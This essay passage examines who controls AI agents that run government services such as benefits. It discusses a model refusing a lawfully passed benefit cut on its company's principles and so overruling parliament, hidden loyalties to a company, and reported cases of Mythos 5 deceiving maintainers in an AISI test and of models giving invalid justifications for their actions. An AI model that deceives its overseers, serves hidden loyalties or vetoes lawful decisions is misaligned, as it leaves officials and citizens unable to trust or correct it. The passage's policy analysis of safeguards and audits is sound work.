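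Now suppose the benefits agent pays invented claimants on the orders of a minister's aide, who collects the money. The wrong person has full control of the agent. Better alignment would make the agent less likely to misbehave by itself, but it could make the aide's fraud easier, since he needs an agent that reliably does as he asks. The off switch doesn't protect against the fraud if the aide is in charge of it.

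Hidden loyalties would be worse, because the ministry would believe that it controlled a model that in fact obeyed someone at the company.

Investigators could struggle to tell whether an agent had malfunctioned or a corrupt aide had directed it, since the aide would have a motive to blame a malfunction. They couldn't rely on the agent's own account, given the invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found. They would need tamper-proof records of who had instructed the agent and who had changed its training. So even if an AI always remains under human control, citizens still have to ask which people control it.

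### Principles that companies write

AI companies train their models on written principles partly to prevent this kind of abuse. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both companies have invited outside comments, but their own staff decide what the documents contain, and no legislature votes on them. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

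A minister could order the AI agent that administers benefits to cut off people in districts that voted for the opposition. Human clerks might have refused or told a newspaper. If AI has replaced the clerks, a model that refuses the order restores some of that restraint.

But suppose a party wins an election on a promise to cut a benefit and passes a law to do so, and the model refuses because it classes the cut as cruel under its principles. The company's unelected staff would then have overruled parliament.

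The two refusals work in the same way, but the minister's order in the first case is probably illegal, and a court could confirm that. In the second case, the law supports the government. When a clerk refuses, a colleague can take over the file, but every copy of a model may refuse at once, so a few sentences written in San Francisco could halt a whole agency in Warsaw.

A model that refuses a government's order is not giving orders itself. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also not resist correction or shutdown, even when it disagrees, so officials would remain free to have people do the work or to use another company's model. The refusal is a veto only to the extent that officials can't do either. They can prepare for refusals if the company publishes its principles before they buy the model, but unpublished principles could stop them without warning. A government that made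 a company strip out every principle would remove the veto, but also the protection against a minister who uses the model to punish opposition voters.

Written principles don't guarantee good conduct. Anthropic trains its models to be honest, but Mythos 5 deceived the maintainers in AISI's test.

### Four proposed safeguards

One way to keep the protection without the company's veto is to base the AI's refusals on the law instead of the company's principles. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break core constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them to. Cotra proposes a similar rule and also wants internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train a model not to follow it. The law is a better basis for refusing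 an official's order than a company's principles, because elected legislators make it and can change it.

But it may be unclear what the law requires when an order arrives. American courts spent months on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and still disagreed. An AI agent that received a similar order would have to decide within seconds whether it was legal. Its answer would stand until a court ruled, and in the meantime whoever had trained it to interpret the law would have some of a judge's power.

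Cotra's other rule would make companies sell any model they use internally, so outsiders could examine those models. But this could require a company to sell a model that failed its alignment tests. OpenAI shelved such a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, and if its researchers had kept using it, the rule would have forced OpenAI to sell it. Regulators could exempt models that a company uses only for research, but AI research is the internal use that worries Cotra.

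A government can also buy from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends for armies. Suppose three systems check the same benefit claims for fraud and each misses 5% of the false ones. If their errors are unrelated, only one false claim in 8,000 gets past all three. If they share a weakness, all three could miss the same 5%. Some weaknesses seem to be shared, since Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in models from other companies. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a government better against one disloyal supplier than against a fault they all share.

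Outside audits can reveal problems that a company has missed. Anthropic discovered its January incident only because it was preparing records for METR. But some testers say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies now give them far less time before a release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that rapid progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", but says AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

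If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, an auditor who can run only 300 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. The benefits agency, which handles 40,000 claims a month, could expect about 40 cases of this misbehavior in its first month with the model.
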